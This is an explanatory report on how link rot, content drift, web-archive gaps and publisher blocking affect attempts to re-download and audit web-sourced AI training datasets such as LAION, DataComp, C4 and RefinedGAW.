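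If an owner abandons a site, its domain may be parked, showing only a placeholder, often with advertising. Krebs on Security's *Most Parked Domains Now Serving Malicious Content* (2025) reports on a study in which the vast majority of parked domains redirected visitors to scams and malware.

### When a domain changes hands

Someone else can also buy an expired domain and build a new site on it. This happened to Hiberlink, the research project that assembled the list of references Jones and colleagues used. Williams (2025) reported in *DataShare Spotlight* that the project's web address now belongs to a company selling "virtual data rooms".

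The new owner of a domain controls what every old address on it returns. If a dataset is distributed as a list of URLs, that owner can change the pictures that later downloaders receive, while the captions on the published list stay the same. Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs from 2010.

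The researchers found no sign that anyone had used this to tamper with a dataset. They searched for domains that had both changed images and a new owner. In CC3M, an older collection of 3.3 million captioned images for which they had the original files, they checked every domain with more than ten images and found one such domain. A domain trader had bought it and was serving an advertisement in response to every image request. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious. The search covered only the period up to August 2022, so it cannot rule out later tampering.

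An auditor's copy can differ from the developer's even if nobody acts in bad faith. Carlini and colleagues estimated that LAION-400M was still being downloaded at least ten times a month from August 2022, and each download contained whatever the addresses returned that day.

*Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) examines whether an auditor can tell which images Stable Diffusion was trained on. The test needed images that were certainly in the training corpus. The researchers took images from LAION-5B, but about 10% of the links were dead, and they could not guarantee that the others still returned the pictures the model had seen.

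### Why drift can mislead more than a dead link

A dead link usually returns an error, so the auditor knows that something is missing. Jones and colleagues point out that a reader who follows a drifted link gets no such warning and may mistake the new content for the original.

An auditor can measure how much uncertainty missing pages add to a count. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of 1,000 listed pages originally contained a private phone number. Two hundred are dead, and 80 of the other 800 contain one now. If those 800 are unchanged, the original total was between 80 and 280, depending on what was on the dead pages. But if 100 of the 800 have drifted, the original total could have been anything from 0 to 380. An auditor who hasn't noticed the drift will still report 80 to 280.

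Drift can also make sound data look faulty or hide a real problem. If an advertisement has replaced the museum's photograph, the caption "steam engine" looks like a labelling error that the developer failed to catch. If the owner of another site has deleted a private phone number since the crawl, the page looks harmless, though the model may have trained on the number.

A drifted page can still be more useful than a dead one. If the museum has only changed its opening hours, the page may be enough to trace the paragraphs. But the auditor needs an old copy to be sure that nothing else has changed. The date on the page is not enough, as the CDC's silent edits show.

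## What web archives keep and what they miss

An auditor looking for an old copy of a web page usually tries the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine first. It has been saving pages since 1996. According to *Lost, But Preserved* (Alam and Graham, 2025), the archive grows by more than 1.8 billion addresses a day.

In April 2026, the Internet Archive reported how many of the addresses in the Pew study it had saved. The check covered all 5.4 million addresses, which consisted of about a million general web pages plus news pages, government pages and references from Wikipedia.

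| | At least one capture | No capture |
|---|---|---|
| Address still works | 56% | 18% |
| Address is dead | 16% | 10% |

An auditor with 100,000 addresses of the same mix would have four groups to deal with:

- 56,000 still work and have a capture, so the auditor can compare the old and new versions.
- 18,000 still work but have no capture. The auditor can download these pages but can't tell whether they have drifted. The Wayback Machine will save a page on request, but that preserves only today's version.
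- 16,000 are dead but have a capture.
- 10,000 are dead and have no capture. Some may survive in smaller archives, which the Internet Archive did not check, or at a new address. A project called FABLE looks for pages that have moved, using search engines, old redirects and patterns in how a site has changed its addresses.

The auditor can get some version of 90,000 pages, but an old copy of only 72,000.

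These percentages are shares of all the addresses. Of the 26,000 dead addresses in the example, 16,000, or 62%, have a capture. But in the summary at the top of the post, Sawood Alam of the Internet Archive writes that the Wayback Machine has "rescued roughly 15% of those otherwise dead pages", and the organization's help page repeats the claim. If that were right, the auditor could recover only 3,900 of the 26,000. The 15% seems to be a share of all addresses, including working ones, so the summary greatly understates the share of dead pages the archive has saved.

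### Which dead pages have a capture

The archive has saved a smaller share of dead pages from the general web, which is closer to what a training corpus contains. In Pew's sample of about a million general web pages, 27% were dead, including 13% that the archive had captured, so an auditor could recover about half of the dead pages.

Even that figure overstates how many older pages are archived. Pew drew its general sample from Common Crawl, and the Internet Archive has loaded Common Crawl's data from recent years into the Wayback Machine. A page from 2022 may therefore be in both the sample and the archive because Common Crawl captured it. As a result, nearly all the dead pages from 2021 to 2023 have a capture.

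Pew's yearly figures allow a rough correction. Each year has about the same number of pages, and 2021 to 2023 account for about 4 of the 27 percentage points of dead pages. If the Wayback Machine has nearly all the dead pages from those three years, it has only about 39% of the dead pages from earlier years (9 of the other 23 points). The Internet Archive's own figure for 2013 is almost the same, at 38%. So out of 100,000 general pages from 2013 to 2020, about 31,000 would be dead, and roughly 19,000 of those would have no capture.

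Two other samples give much higher rates, but both are biased toward archived pages. The Wayback Machine had captures of about 95% of the dead links from 2013 New York Times pages, but those links came from archived copies of the newspaper, and the researchers acknowledge that links on archived pages are more likely to be in the archive too. The Old Dominion rate is 100% because every address in the sample came from the Wayback Machine's index.

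An entry in the index doesn't guarantee a usable copy either. Garg and colleagues found that 11% of the Old Dominion addresses had no capture with the ordinary success code, 200, so an auditor would find only other responses, such as errors and redirects. The Internet Archive's check of the Pew addresses also didn't account for soft 404s.

Archives miss some kinds of pages more often than others. Alam and Graham list paywalls, login screens, heavy use of scripts, blocks on automated visitors, and content that varies by country among the things that make a page hard to save. A crawler may also discover a page too late. Archivists do best when they know in advance that pages are at risk, as they did before the change of US administration in January 2025. Bowman (2025) reports in *Humming along in an old church, the Internet Archive is more relevant* that six weeks after the inauguration, the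 Internet Archive had catalogued some 73,000 pages that had since disappeared from government websites.

### Captures from the wrong day

A capture shows a page as it was when the archive's crawler visited, which may be years before or after the training crawl. In early 2022, Garg and colleagues counted 3.8 billion captures of their 27.3 million addresses. The mean was about 139 per address, but a few addresses with up to millions of captures raised it. The median was seven, and 6.4 million addresses (23%) had only one. Since the sample favoured addresses that the archive captured often, the median for the whole archive is probably lower.

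The Wayback Machine also stops returning to most pages. For deep links, the first and last captures were about three years apart on average, compared with 14 years for home pages. In 2021, the crawler did not visit 83% of the sample. If a developer had fetched those pages that year, an auditor would have no capture from that year to compare with the developer's copy.

Suppose the archive captured a museum's page about a steam engine seven times, evenly spaced over three years. A training crawl during those years would be at most three months from the nearest capture. But if the crawl came two years after the last capture, the curator could have rewritten the whole page in between, and an auditor would have no way to tell.

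Two captures of a page can sometimes show what it contained in the time between them. If a museum page's text was identical in March and September 2020, a crawler that visited in June probably got the same text. Only about 30% of the scientific references that Jones and colleagues studied passed this test, and an auditor can't use it on an address with a single capture.

### Other web archives

Smaller archives fill some of the gaps. Alam and Graham searched many archives at once for captures of the Smithsonian Institution's home page and found about 19,000 in 11 of them. About 88% were in the Wayback Machine or Archive-It, another Internet Archive service. The Library of Congress had 651. An obscure page is unlikely to be in so many archives.

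An archive may also hold captures that the public can't see. A cyberattack on the British Library in 2023 took down the UK Web Archive, which didn't return until October 26, 2026. According to the British Library's *UK Web Archive restored* (2026), users can search only captures from before December 2022, and they must go to a reading room to view most of them. For now, auditors can't use the archive to check a page that a developer crawled in 2023 or later.

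### Common Crawl as an archive

If a developer trained on a known Common Crawl release, an auditor can use the same captures, so the dates match. Anyone can also download a release in bulk.

Common Crawl's coverage is much thinner than the Wayback Machine's. Its monthly release of about 2.2 billion pages is not much more than the Wayback Machine adds in a day, although the Wayback Machine's count probably also includes images and scripts. The Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* recommends that Common Crawl be clearer about the limits and biases of its data and rely less on automation to choose what to crawl.

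Besides cutting off long pages, Common Crawl stores very few image files. Its capture of the museum's page might contain the text and the photograph's address, but not the photograph, so an auditor who finds a picture missing can't get the original from Common Crawl.

### Removals from Common Crawl

Publishers have asked Common Crawl to remove articles it has already captured. It agreed to remove material from The New York Times and confirmed a separate request from publishers represented by the Danish Rights Alliance. In November 2025, The Atlantic reported that articles from both were still available and said Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers.

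Common Crawl's director denied this. Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, explains that the organization can't edit its WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity. When it gets a removal request, it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. According to Skrenta, nobody at Common Crawl ever claimed that removal was immediate or complete.

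Skrenta's explanation means that a search of Common Crawl's index can return "no captures" for a page whose text is still in the files. He says such a result "reflects how indices are generated, not what is stored internally". If the museum had asked for removal, an auditor who searched only the index might conclude that its page was not in the training data of a model trained on Common Crawl. To check properly, the auditor would have to search the files of each relevant release, and each has billions of pages.

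Common Crawl publishes a registry of website owners who have opted out, which tells auditors not to trust an empty search result for those sites. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the registry includes the BBC, The Guardian, Reuters and The Washington Post. A single entry from the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association, covers more than 900 news websites.

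Publishers want Common Crawl to remove their content, not just hide its addresses. In April 2026, the News/Media Alliance wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. According to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), the letter urged Common Crawl to honour requests to remove content from dozens of their websites.

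Another trade body, Digital Content Next, then sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter, which Tobitt reported in June. The group demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it already had. The group's lawyers argued that copyright law does not require owners to opt out. They also said Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying with a request, then said much later that the cost of the technical work had prevented it from doing so. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. He had earlier said that Common Crawl answers such requests promptly, and that its small team manages an archive of many petabytes.

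If Common Crawl did delete the articles from its old releases, developers who had already downloaded those releases would still have the articles, but outside auditors would lose some of their best evidence about early models. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, The New York Times said Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

### How websites shut out crawlers

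Website owners can avoid the need for removals by keeping crawlers out. In the largest study of this, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers, examined about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public training corpora. The resulting paper, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), reports a sharp rise in restrictions within a single year. By April 2024, robots.txt files barred crawlers from about 5% of the text in C4, a corpus made from a 2019 Common Crawl release, and from 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4's text.

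C4 already contained all of this text, so the new rules could affect only later crawls. The researchers used old versions of robots.txt files and terms of service from the Wayback Machine to find out when each website had changed its rules.

Since then, news publishers have increasingly shut out the Wayback Machine too. In January 2026, Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez of Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news websites and found that 241 disallowed at least one of four crawlers associated with the Internet Archive.

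Most of the 241 belonged to one company, USA Today Co., formerly Gannett. Nieman Lab put the share at 87% in its January report, which Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes, and at about 80% in a later article. The higher figure fits the other numbers better, because the company owned 18% of the 1,167 websites, or about 210, and 87% of 241 is also about 210. Among the 957 websites with other owners, that would leave 31 that disallowed a crawler, or about 3%.

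By May, the number of sites limiting the Internet Archive's access had risen to 382. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) counts 342 local news sites among them. Their owners include five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States. But the increase since January overstates how fast the practice spread, because the reporters added websites from outside the original list and began counting another crawler, Heritrix.

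Some of these rules may have no effect. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Nieman Lab that it does not use a crawler called "ia_archiver-web.archive.org", one of the names the reporters counted. They included it because publishers believe that the Internet Archive uses it. In another widely reported count, the AI-detection company Originality AI found 23 major news sites blocking "ia_archiverbot", according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). Graham said that the Wayback Machine does not use that crawler either. Such counts are more reliable evidence of what publishers want than of what the archive has lost.

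### What each kind of block does

A rule in robots.txt only asks a crawler to stay away. Some websites have gone further, and the differences matter to an auditor.

| Website | Measure | What an auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | A "hard block" on the archive's crawlers, reported from late 2025 | New captures |
| The Guardian | Exclusion from the archive's data interface (API), and articles filtered out of its address search | Public access to captures of articles, though home pages and topic pages remain |
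| Des Moines Register (USA Today Co.) | Exclusion of its address from the Wayback Machine | Public access to all captures, including old ones |
| Reddit | Since August 2025, permission to save only the home page | New captures of posts, comments and profiles |

Blocking an archive's crawler prevents new captures but leaves old ones in place, so it does little harm to audits of models trained before the block began. An exclusion can hide captures from any year. However, The Guardian still lets the crawler in, so the archive may have a dated copy of an article that it could produce later if a court or the newspaper wanted it.

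Licensing widens the gap in access between developers and outsiders. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, notes in the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026) that The New York Times and Reddit have made deals with AI companies. A developer with a licence can get new articles or posts that the Wayback Machine can't save. The developer and the publisher may then hold the only dated copies.

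### The argument over blocking

Publishers fear that AI companies will use the archive to get articles they can no longer take directly from the publishers' sites. A spokesperson for The New York Times told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies and others "unfettered access to Times content" without authorization. Another spokesperson says in The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* that AI companies are already using this content to compete with the newspaper.

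The Guardian worries most about the Internet Archive's API, which lets a program request captures in bulk. Robert Hahn, the newspaper's head of business affairs, calls it "an obvious place" for AI companies to plug in their machines. He considers the Wayback Machine "less risky" because its data is less well structured. Pixel Envy quotes him in *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

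Masnick, who opposes the blocking, thinks publishers are doing it mainly to strengthen their bargaining position in licensing talks, since a free source of the same articles would lower the price they could charge. Kendra Albert, a media lawyer on the same podcast, points out that heavy crawling also raises websites' bandwidth bills. A small publisher may not have the expertise to tell an archive's crawler from an AI company's, and a lawyer may find a ban on all crawlers easier to defend.

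In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Graham calls the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded". He says the Wayback Machine is for human readers, and his team limits request rates, filters traffic and watches for new patterns of scraping. The Internet Archive's terms allow use of its collections only for scholarship and research. On the podcast, he adds that his team has reduced or eliminated bulk access to material from certain news organizations, in some cases working with them.

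The evidence that AI companies have scraped web archives is mixed. None of the news publishers that spoke to Nieman Lab could confirm that an AI company had taken their articles from the Wayback Machine. But this could have happened without their knowledge, because the requests would go to the Internet Archive's servers and would not appear in a publisher's own logs. Reddit said it had caught AI companies taking its data from the Wayback Machine, according to a Verge report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The Next Web also cites a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found data from the Internet Archive in major training datasets. Neither finding shows how well the archive's current limits work.

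Those limits also affect auditors. A researcher who requests captures of 100,000 pages looks much like a company collecting training data, even if the archive's terms permit the research.

Archivists' strongest argument is that publishers do not reliably preserve their own work. Graham says people can now read articles from Apple Daily, a Hong Kong newspaper that closed under political pressure, only in the Wayback Machine. He also says a senior researcher at The New York Times thanked him for material that the newspaper could not find in its own archives. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says the Wayback Machine is often the only way to see how a publisher has changed an article. He wants the courts to settle the dispute over AI training without sacrificing the public record.

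Graham says the vast majority of news organizations still welcome archiving, and the 3% figure for publishers other than USA Today Co. is consistent with that, at least for January 2026. But the websites that have restricted access include some of the largest, and their articles are the ones AI companies pay for.

Some publishers and archivists are trying to cooperate. The Guardian worked with the Internet Archive to put its limits in place. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) describes a programme, run with two journalism organizations, that aims to train 300 newsrooms in digital preservation by the end of 2027. The first group had 33 newsrooms. On its help page, last updated on June 26, 2026, the Internet Archive says it works with publishers on their concerns, but it names no publisher that has lifted a block.

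## What happens when a published dataset is downloaded again

A re-download trial fetches the contents of a URL-list dataset again and measures how much is still available. If the researchers have the original content or a hash of it, they can also measure how much is unchanged. In a trial from August 2026, 36% of the listed web pages came back, but only about 9% came back with nearly the same text. In trials of image lists, roughly 76% to 90% of addresses still returned a picture, but those trials did not check whether each picture was the original.

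### The RefinedGAW trial

RefinedGAW contains 122 million texts from the websites of German universities, or about 315 billion tokens. Its developers took them from 26 crawls that the German Academic Web, a research archive, made between October 2012 and June 2025. They have the full text but publish only an index, which gives each text's address, capture dates, length and quality ratings. *RefinedGAW* explains that European copyright law lets researchers mine web pages but leaves it unclear whether they may share the resulting corpus. The developers therefore followed LAION's example and have users fetch the pages themselves, with a program that downloads each one and extracts the text.

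Unlike most URL lists, the index identifies each text by a hash of its contents, so a user can tell whether a new download gives exactly the same text.

The developers tried this on August 3, 2026. They drew 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDFs at random, half of each from the top 10% of their quality ranking and half from the rest. Weighting the two halves to represent the whole index gives these results, as shares of all the records sampled:

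| Stage reached | Web pages | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Source downloaded | 36% | 40% |
| Text extracted | 29% | 40% |
| Text at least 0.8 similar to the original (Jaccard, five-word runs) | 9% | 25% |
| Text identical to the original | 5% | 8% |

Among web pages that still returned text, only about a third met the 0.8 similarity threshold. Outside the top 10%, the median similarity was 0.28. If the old and new versions of a page are equally long, a score of 0.28 means they share a little over 40% of their five-word sequences.

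These figures exaggerate how often a typical university page changes, because each distinct text is a separate record, even when several come from the same address. A page edited between crawls can supply ten records, and today's version can exactly match at most one of them. The low figures are still the right ones for someone rebuilding the corpus, since it contains all ten texts.

PDFs change less, and 56% of the downloaded PDFs were byte-for-byte identical to the archived files. Yet extracting the text again reproduced the stored text for only 36% of these identical files. The developers had converted each page to an image and used a neural network to read it, and the network's output can vary with the hardware and with how the program groups its work. The 8% in the last row therefore mostly reflects unstable text recognition, and the 25% in the row above is a better guide to how much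 of the content survives.

Three causes account for more than 90% of the failed downloads:

| Cause | Share of web pages | Share of PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| File missing | 25% | 22% |
| Barred by the site's current robots.txt | 21% | 19% |
| Domain name not found | 13% | 14% |

A page that robots.txt bars crawlers from downloading may still open in a browser. If all of these pages are still online, a person could open about 57% of the web pages instead of 36%. The archive's crawler also obeyed robots.txt, so many of these sites probably tightened their rules after the capture. The program's developers apply today's rules because, for most of the years the crawls cover, website owners had no machine-readable way to opt out of data mining. An outside auditor who uses the program therefore loses a fifth of the pages to rules that did not stop the original crawl.

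Older texts are much less likely to be retrievable. For texts from the June 2025 crawl, 75% of web pages and 83% of PDFs could still be retrieved 14 months later. For the February 2013 crawl, the shares were 19% and 18%. Pew found a much higher share, 62%, for pages from 2013, partly because it counted pages that refused requests as alive and its sample leaned towards durable pages.

Other public corpora are unlikely to fill the gaps. The developers searched three large German datasets, two of them built from Common Crawl, for near-copies of their German texts and found no candidates for 88% of the texts. The original captures still exist in the archive, and the developers may give named researchers temporary access to the full text for non-commercial replication. The trial therefore measures what is lost to someone who has only the public index.

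### Trials with images

The broadest trial, *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (Lakic, Rossetto and Bernstein, 2023), tested more than 270 million addresses from 24 datasets, many of them small or medium-sized, and found that over 20% of the content was no longer available. This figure pools all the addresses, so the largest datasets dominate it, and the loss in a particular dataset may be much higher or lower. The study found no statistically significant correlations across the datasets, partly because the lists do not give a date for each address. Failures were also hard to sort by cause, because servers returned 42 different codes in the 4xx range, some of which have no generally accepted meaning.

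Later trials used DataComp, a 2023 benchmark in which researchers try to find the best training data for a fixed training recipe. Its image-text pairs come from CommonPool. Chou and Alam (2024), in *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, downloaded two filtered DataComp subsets in October and November 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old. They retrieved 87.3% of the images in the smaller subset and 88.4% in the larger.

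DataComp-1B, the best-known dataset from DataComp, contains 1.39 billion pairs. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1.121 billion of its addresses, or 81%, were valid. But the list includes 148 million duplicate addresses. Removing duplicates from the download left 1.118 billion images, only slightly fewer than before, which suggests that the 1.121 billion already excluded most of them. If so, the 1.121 billion should be compared with the 1.24 billion distinct addresses, of which 90% still worked. The download took place less than two years after DataComp was released.

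Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) report the newest count in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*. By April 3, 2026, they had tried 372 million of the 941 million addresses in a DataComp list, and 76.1% of those tried had returned a file. Servers refused the request for 6.5% and reported a missing file for 6.4%, while another 2.9% had no working domain name.

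The same table in the paper gives a much lower figure, 39.6%, for "usable" images. Most of the difference comes from a size filter rather than web decay. The team discarded every image whose shorter side was under 256 pixels, which removed 34.9% of the addresses tried. A few of these images may have been placeholders that a website shows in place of a deleted photograph, but most were probably just small pictures.

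| Trial | List | Date of download | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakic and colleagues | 24 multimedia datasets | 2023 or earlier | Under 80% |
| *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* | Part of LAION-5B | 2023 or earlier | About 90% |
| Chou and Alam | Two filtered DataComp subsets | October–November 2023 | 87% and 88% |
| Chun and colleagues | DataComp-1B | 2023 or 2024 | 81% of entries, perhaps 90% of distinct addresses |
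| Oh and colleagues | 372 million DataComp addresses | Up to April 2026 | 76% |

The DataComp results fit a pattern of fast early losses and slower later ones: losses were about 12% by late 2023 and about 24% by April 2026. But these results don't give a measured rate of decay, because each team started from a different selection, and Oh and colleagues had tried to download only 40% of theirs.

Judging by the LAION-400M comparison, the share of DataComp images that have stayed the same may be well below the share that still download.

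### Which items go missing

Losing items at random does little harm to a large sample. If 20% of the entries disappear at random, the margin of error on any average grows by about 12%, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size (1/√0.8 ≈ 1.12). With hundreds of millions of entries, that increase would be too small to notice.

Uneven loss shifts the mix, as it did with the Turkish and Japanese tweets. Suppose that a group makes up a share *p* of the original list, that a share *s*_g of the group survives, and that a share *s* of the whole list survives. After the re-download, the group's share is

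*p*′ = *p* × *s*_g / *s*

Downloading a dataset again changes each group's share of the pages when the groups survive at different rates, as they do in RefinedGAW. If an auditor took equal numbers of web pages from the February 2013 and June 2025 crawls and fetched them again, 80% of the pages retrieved would be from the 2025 crawl.

Quality has a smaller effect. The top 10% of RefinedGAW's web pages by quality make up 12.5% of the pages that still download, and 22% of those whose text is at least 0.8 similar to the dataset's copy. They download more often partly because higher-ranked pages tend to come from more recent crawls. Adjusting for crawl year narrows the gap in download rates between the top 10% and the rest from 10 percentage points to 6. The ranking combines an AI model's ratings of features such as educational value and advertising, and the developers have not checked it against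 human judgement. Even so, an auditor who used only the surviving pages would probably underestimate how much poor or commercial text the corpus contains.

For images, the bias appears much weaker. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compares a random sample of 1,000 images that failed to download with a random sample of 1,000 that downloaded, using properties that CommonPool's makers had recorded. The missing images were slightly larger on average, contained slightly more faces, and had slightly higher CLIP scores. A count of faces in the surviving images would therefore be a little low. The captions of missing images are still on the list, so an auditor can search them for words such as "passport" or "driver's license".

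Web archives help less with images than with pages. The Wayback Machine had a record for 21.3% of the 1,000 failed image addresses, while it had captured about half of the dead pages in Pew's general sample.

Some researchers hide the loss without meaning to. *Theia* describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs. Whenever a download failed permanently, the program tried another address from the remaining 1.7 million, until it had exactly 100,000 images. This gave the team a complete set for its own purposes, but it contains only images that were still online. If photographs of some kinds of disaster disappear sooner than others, replacements from the same list do not correct for this. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a more careful method for a dataset that stores its own images, in which the maintainers replace a withdrawn picture with a similar one.

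### What the losses do to a trained model

Because DataComp fixes the recipe, models from different teams can be compared, and a team that trains on the same data should get nearly the same score as the benchmark's reference model. Chou and Alam trained standard CLIP models on the images they could download. Their scores were close to the reference results but did not match them, and they attribute the difference to the missing images.

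That is plausible, but Chou and Alam could not test it without the missing images. The recipe fixes the total number of training images, counting repeats, at 128 million for the larger subset. The team had 12.3 million distinct images instead of about 13.9 million, so the model trained on each one about ten times instead of nine. Repetition on this scale might slightly reduce accuracy, but so might the team's changes to the training software, and accuracy can also vary by chance between two runs on identical data.

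The missing images did not invalidate the study's main comparison of several ways to arrange pictures and captions in a mathematical space, because at each scale every model learned from the same surviving images. The missing images did matter when the team compared its scores with someone else's.

An experiment with a different purpose shows how much the choice of images can matter. In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) trained models on parts of YFCC, a large collection of Flickr photographs with captions. A model trained on 2 million randomly chosen images got 11.9% right on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. A model trained on 2.2 million images whose captions named one of those categories got 16.7%. The second set was a tenth larger, which is unlikely to explain a relative improvement of 40%. But the researchers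 picked images to suit the test, and dead links do not select images that way. The result suggests that composition can matter at a fixed size, but it is not a good estimate of how much dead links reduce accuracy.

A proper test would need three models with identical training:

- one trained on the full original dataset;
- one trained only on the items that can still be downloaded;
- one trained on a random part of the original, as large as the surviving part.

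The difference between the first and third models would show the effect of having less data, and the difference between the second and third would show the effect of losing some kinds of item more than others. A fourth model, trained on what the surviving addresses return today, would add the effect of altered content. Only someone with an intact copy of the dataset can make these comparisons. RefinedGAW's developers could, because they have the original texts and a program that fetches the current ones, but they have not yet trained any models on the data.

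Altered content can also distort an audit that involves no new training. Suppose a membership inference test correctly flags 60% of the images a model trained on and wrongly flags 5% of other images. The auditor measures the test's success rate on images downloaded from the training list. If websites have replaced a tenth of the originals with images the model never saw, the measured rate drops to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5% = 54.5%. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* points out that such errors occur only among the supposed training images. They therefore make the test look weaker than it is.

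### When a publisher withdraws the dataset

Link rot gradually removes a dataset's contents but leaves the list of links in place. When LAION withdrew LAION-5B, by contrast, nearly all the pictures stayed online, but new users could no longer get the list from LAION.

The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, has about 6% fewer pairs than the original. If LAION only removed entries and 80% of the remaining addresses still work, a new download would contain about three quarters of the original pairs. An auditor needs the old list to know exactly which entries are gone. But anyone who still has a copy has good reason not to share it, because it links to suspected abuse material.

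Withdrawing a snapshot dataset removes the content itself. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 plain-text books, many under copyright, was part of the Pile, a public training corpus from 2020. Its main host took it down in August 2023 after a complaint from the Danish Rights Alliance. By then, many developers had downloaded it. Meta's 2023 paper on its first LLaMA language model, for example, lists Books3 among the training data. Unofficial copies continued to circulate, but an auditor who uses one takes a legal risk and needs a hash from a trusted source to confirm that it is complete.

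Both withdrawals had serious reasons, and reversing them would not be a sensible way to help auditors. But withdrawing a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it, and afterwards independent researchers usually can't examine the data those models learned from.

### Rebuilding a corpus from saved captures

A corpus made from Common Crawl avoids most of these problems, but an auditor who wants the same text has to repeat every processing step. In RefinedGAW, those steps reduced 1.96 billion captures to 122 million distinct texts, or 6%. For web pages, 58% of the captures were lost because the extraction tool failed or found 300 characters or fewer. Removing exact copies then cut the rest by 86%.

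*RefinedGAW* gives the version and settings of the extraction tool and the exact release of the text-recognition model. With the raw captures, another team could rebuild the web pages quite faithfully. The PDFs would be harder because reading them took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which few auditors could afford. Even if they did, the trial suggests that most of the texts would come out slightly different. Small differences hardly matter for training a comparable model, but they make a hash check fail.

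C4 is an example of a rebuild that worked. Google published the code for making C4 but not the text. The Allen Institute for AI later ran the code on the same Common Crawl release and published the result, so anyone can now download the corpus without visiting the original websites.

LLaMA's training data was harder to reproduce because Meta's description was incomplete. Meta reported using five Common Crawl releases from between 2017 and 2020 but did not identify them, and Common Crawl published dozens in those years. RedPajama, an open project that set out in 2023 to recreate the corpus, had to choose five releases itself. It could therefore only approximate what Meta had used, even though all the captures were still online.

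## Tracing where training examples came from

To trace a training example, an auditor has to find the page it came from, the owner of the content, the date someone copied it, and the licence or refusal that applied on that date. Even a perfect copy may include none of this information. If an auditor finds a museum's photograph of a steam engine on a developer's disk, the file could have come from the museum's site, a hobbyist's blog or a photo agency, and each may have set different terms.

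Audits of image datasets have rarely recovered all of this information, partly because links have died and partly because the datasets never included some of it.

### Signs of refusal in CommonPool

Lee and colleagues searched CommonPool for signs that owners did not want others to copy their images or train on them. They took two of its smaller releases, with 12.8 million and 128 million entries, and kept the entries with English captions. The images for about 76% of these could still be downloaded, which left 4.8 million images in the smaller sample and 47.7 million in the larger.

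The researchers looked for copyright notices in the caption, in any text visible in the picture, and in the EXIF data, the details that cameras and editing programs store inside an image file. The smaller sample gave these counts:

| Where the notice was | Images | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 10,585 | 0.22% |
| Text in the picture | 4,307 | 0.09% |
| EXIF data | 108,951 | 2.27% |
| At least one of these | 123,096 | 2.56% |

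Hardly any image had a notice in more than one place, so an auditor who read only the captions would have missed over 90% of the notices. The larger sample gave nearly the same share, and scaling it up suggests that CommonPool has about 122 million English-captioned images with a notice. That estimate covers only images that still downloaded. If the images that no longer downloaded had notices equally often, the original number was about 160 million. Almost nine in ten of the notices were in EXIF data, which, unlike the captions, disappears when a link dies.

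Watermarks are harder to count. The researchers checked 955 random images themselves and found watermarks on 106, or 11%. The best of the four detection programs they tried found 59% of the watermarked images, and about half the images it flagged had no watermark. LAION-5B's published watermark scores did worse. At the usual cut-off, only about a third of the flagged images had a watermark.

A website's terms of service can also prohibit copying anything it hosts. Lee and colleagues read the terms of the 50 domains that supplied the most images to the smaller sample, about 2.1 million in total. About 60% of these images came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping (automated bulk copying), and 33% came from domains that allow only personal, research or non-commercial use.

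### The missing page address

Those terms belong to whoever stores the image file, which is often not the website that displayed it. The museum might keep its photographs on Amazon's servers, at an address ending in amazonaws.com. Amazon's terms do not show what the museum allows. An auditor needs the address of the museum's page to find that out, but CommonPool and LAION-5B both omit it.

Lee and colleagues recorded the licence as "Not Applicable" for 46.9% of the images from the top 50 domains, mainly because the company storing a file does not set its licence. Content delivery companies stored 27.1% of the images and website hosting services 18.6%.

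Some hosts reveal more than others about where an image came from. Taylor and colleagues studied LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION-5B images that an AI model rated as attractive, and found that 25 domains supplied about 52% of its highest-rated images. Several of these domains, such as DeviantArt and SmugMug, are sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work. An auditor can guess from such an address that the image came from an independent artist, but may not be able to tell which one.

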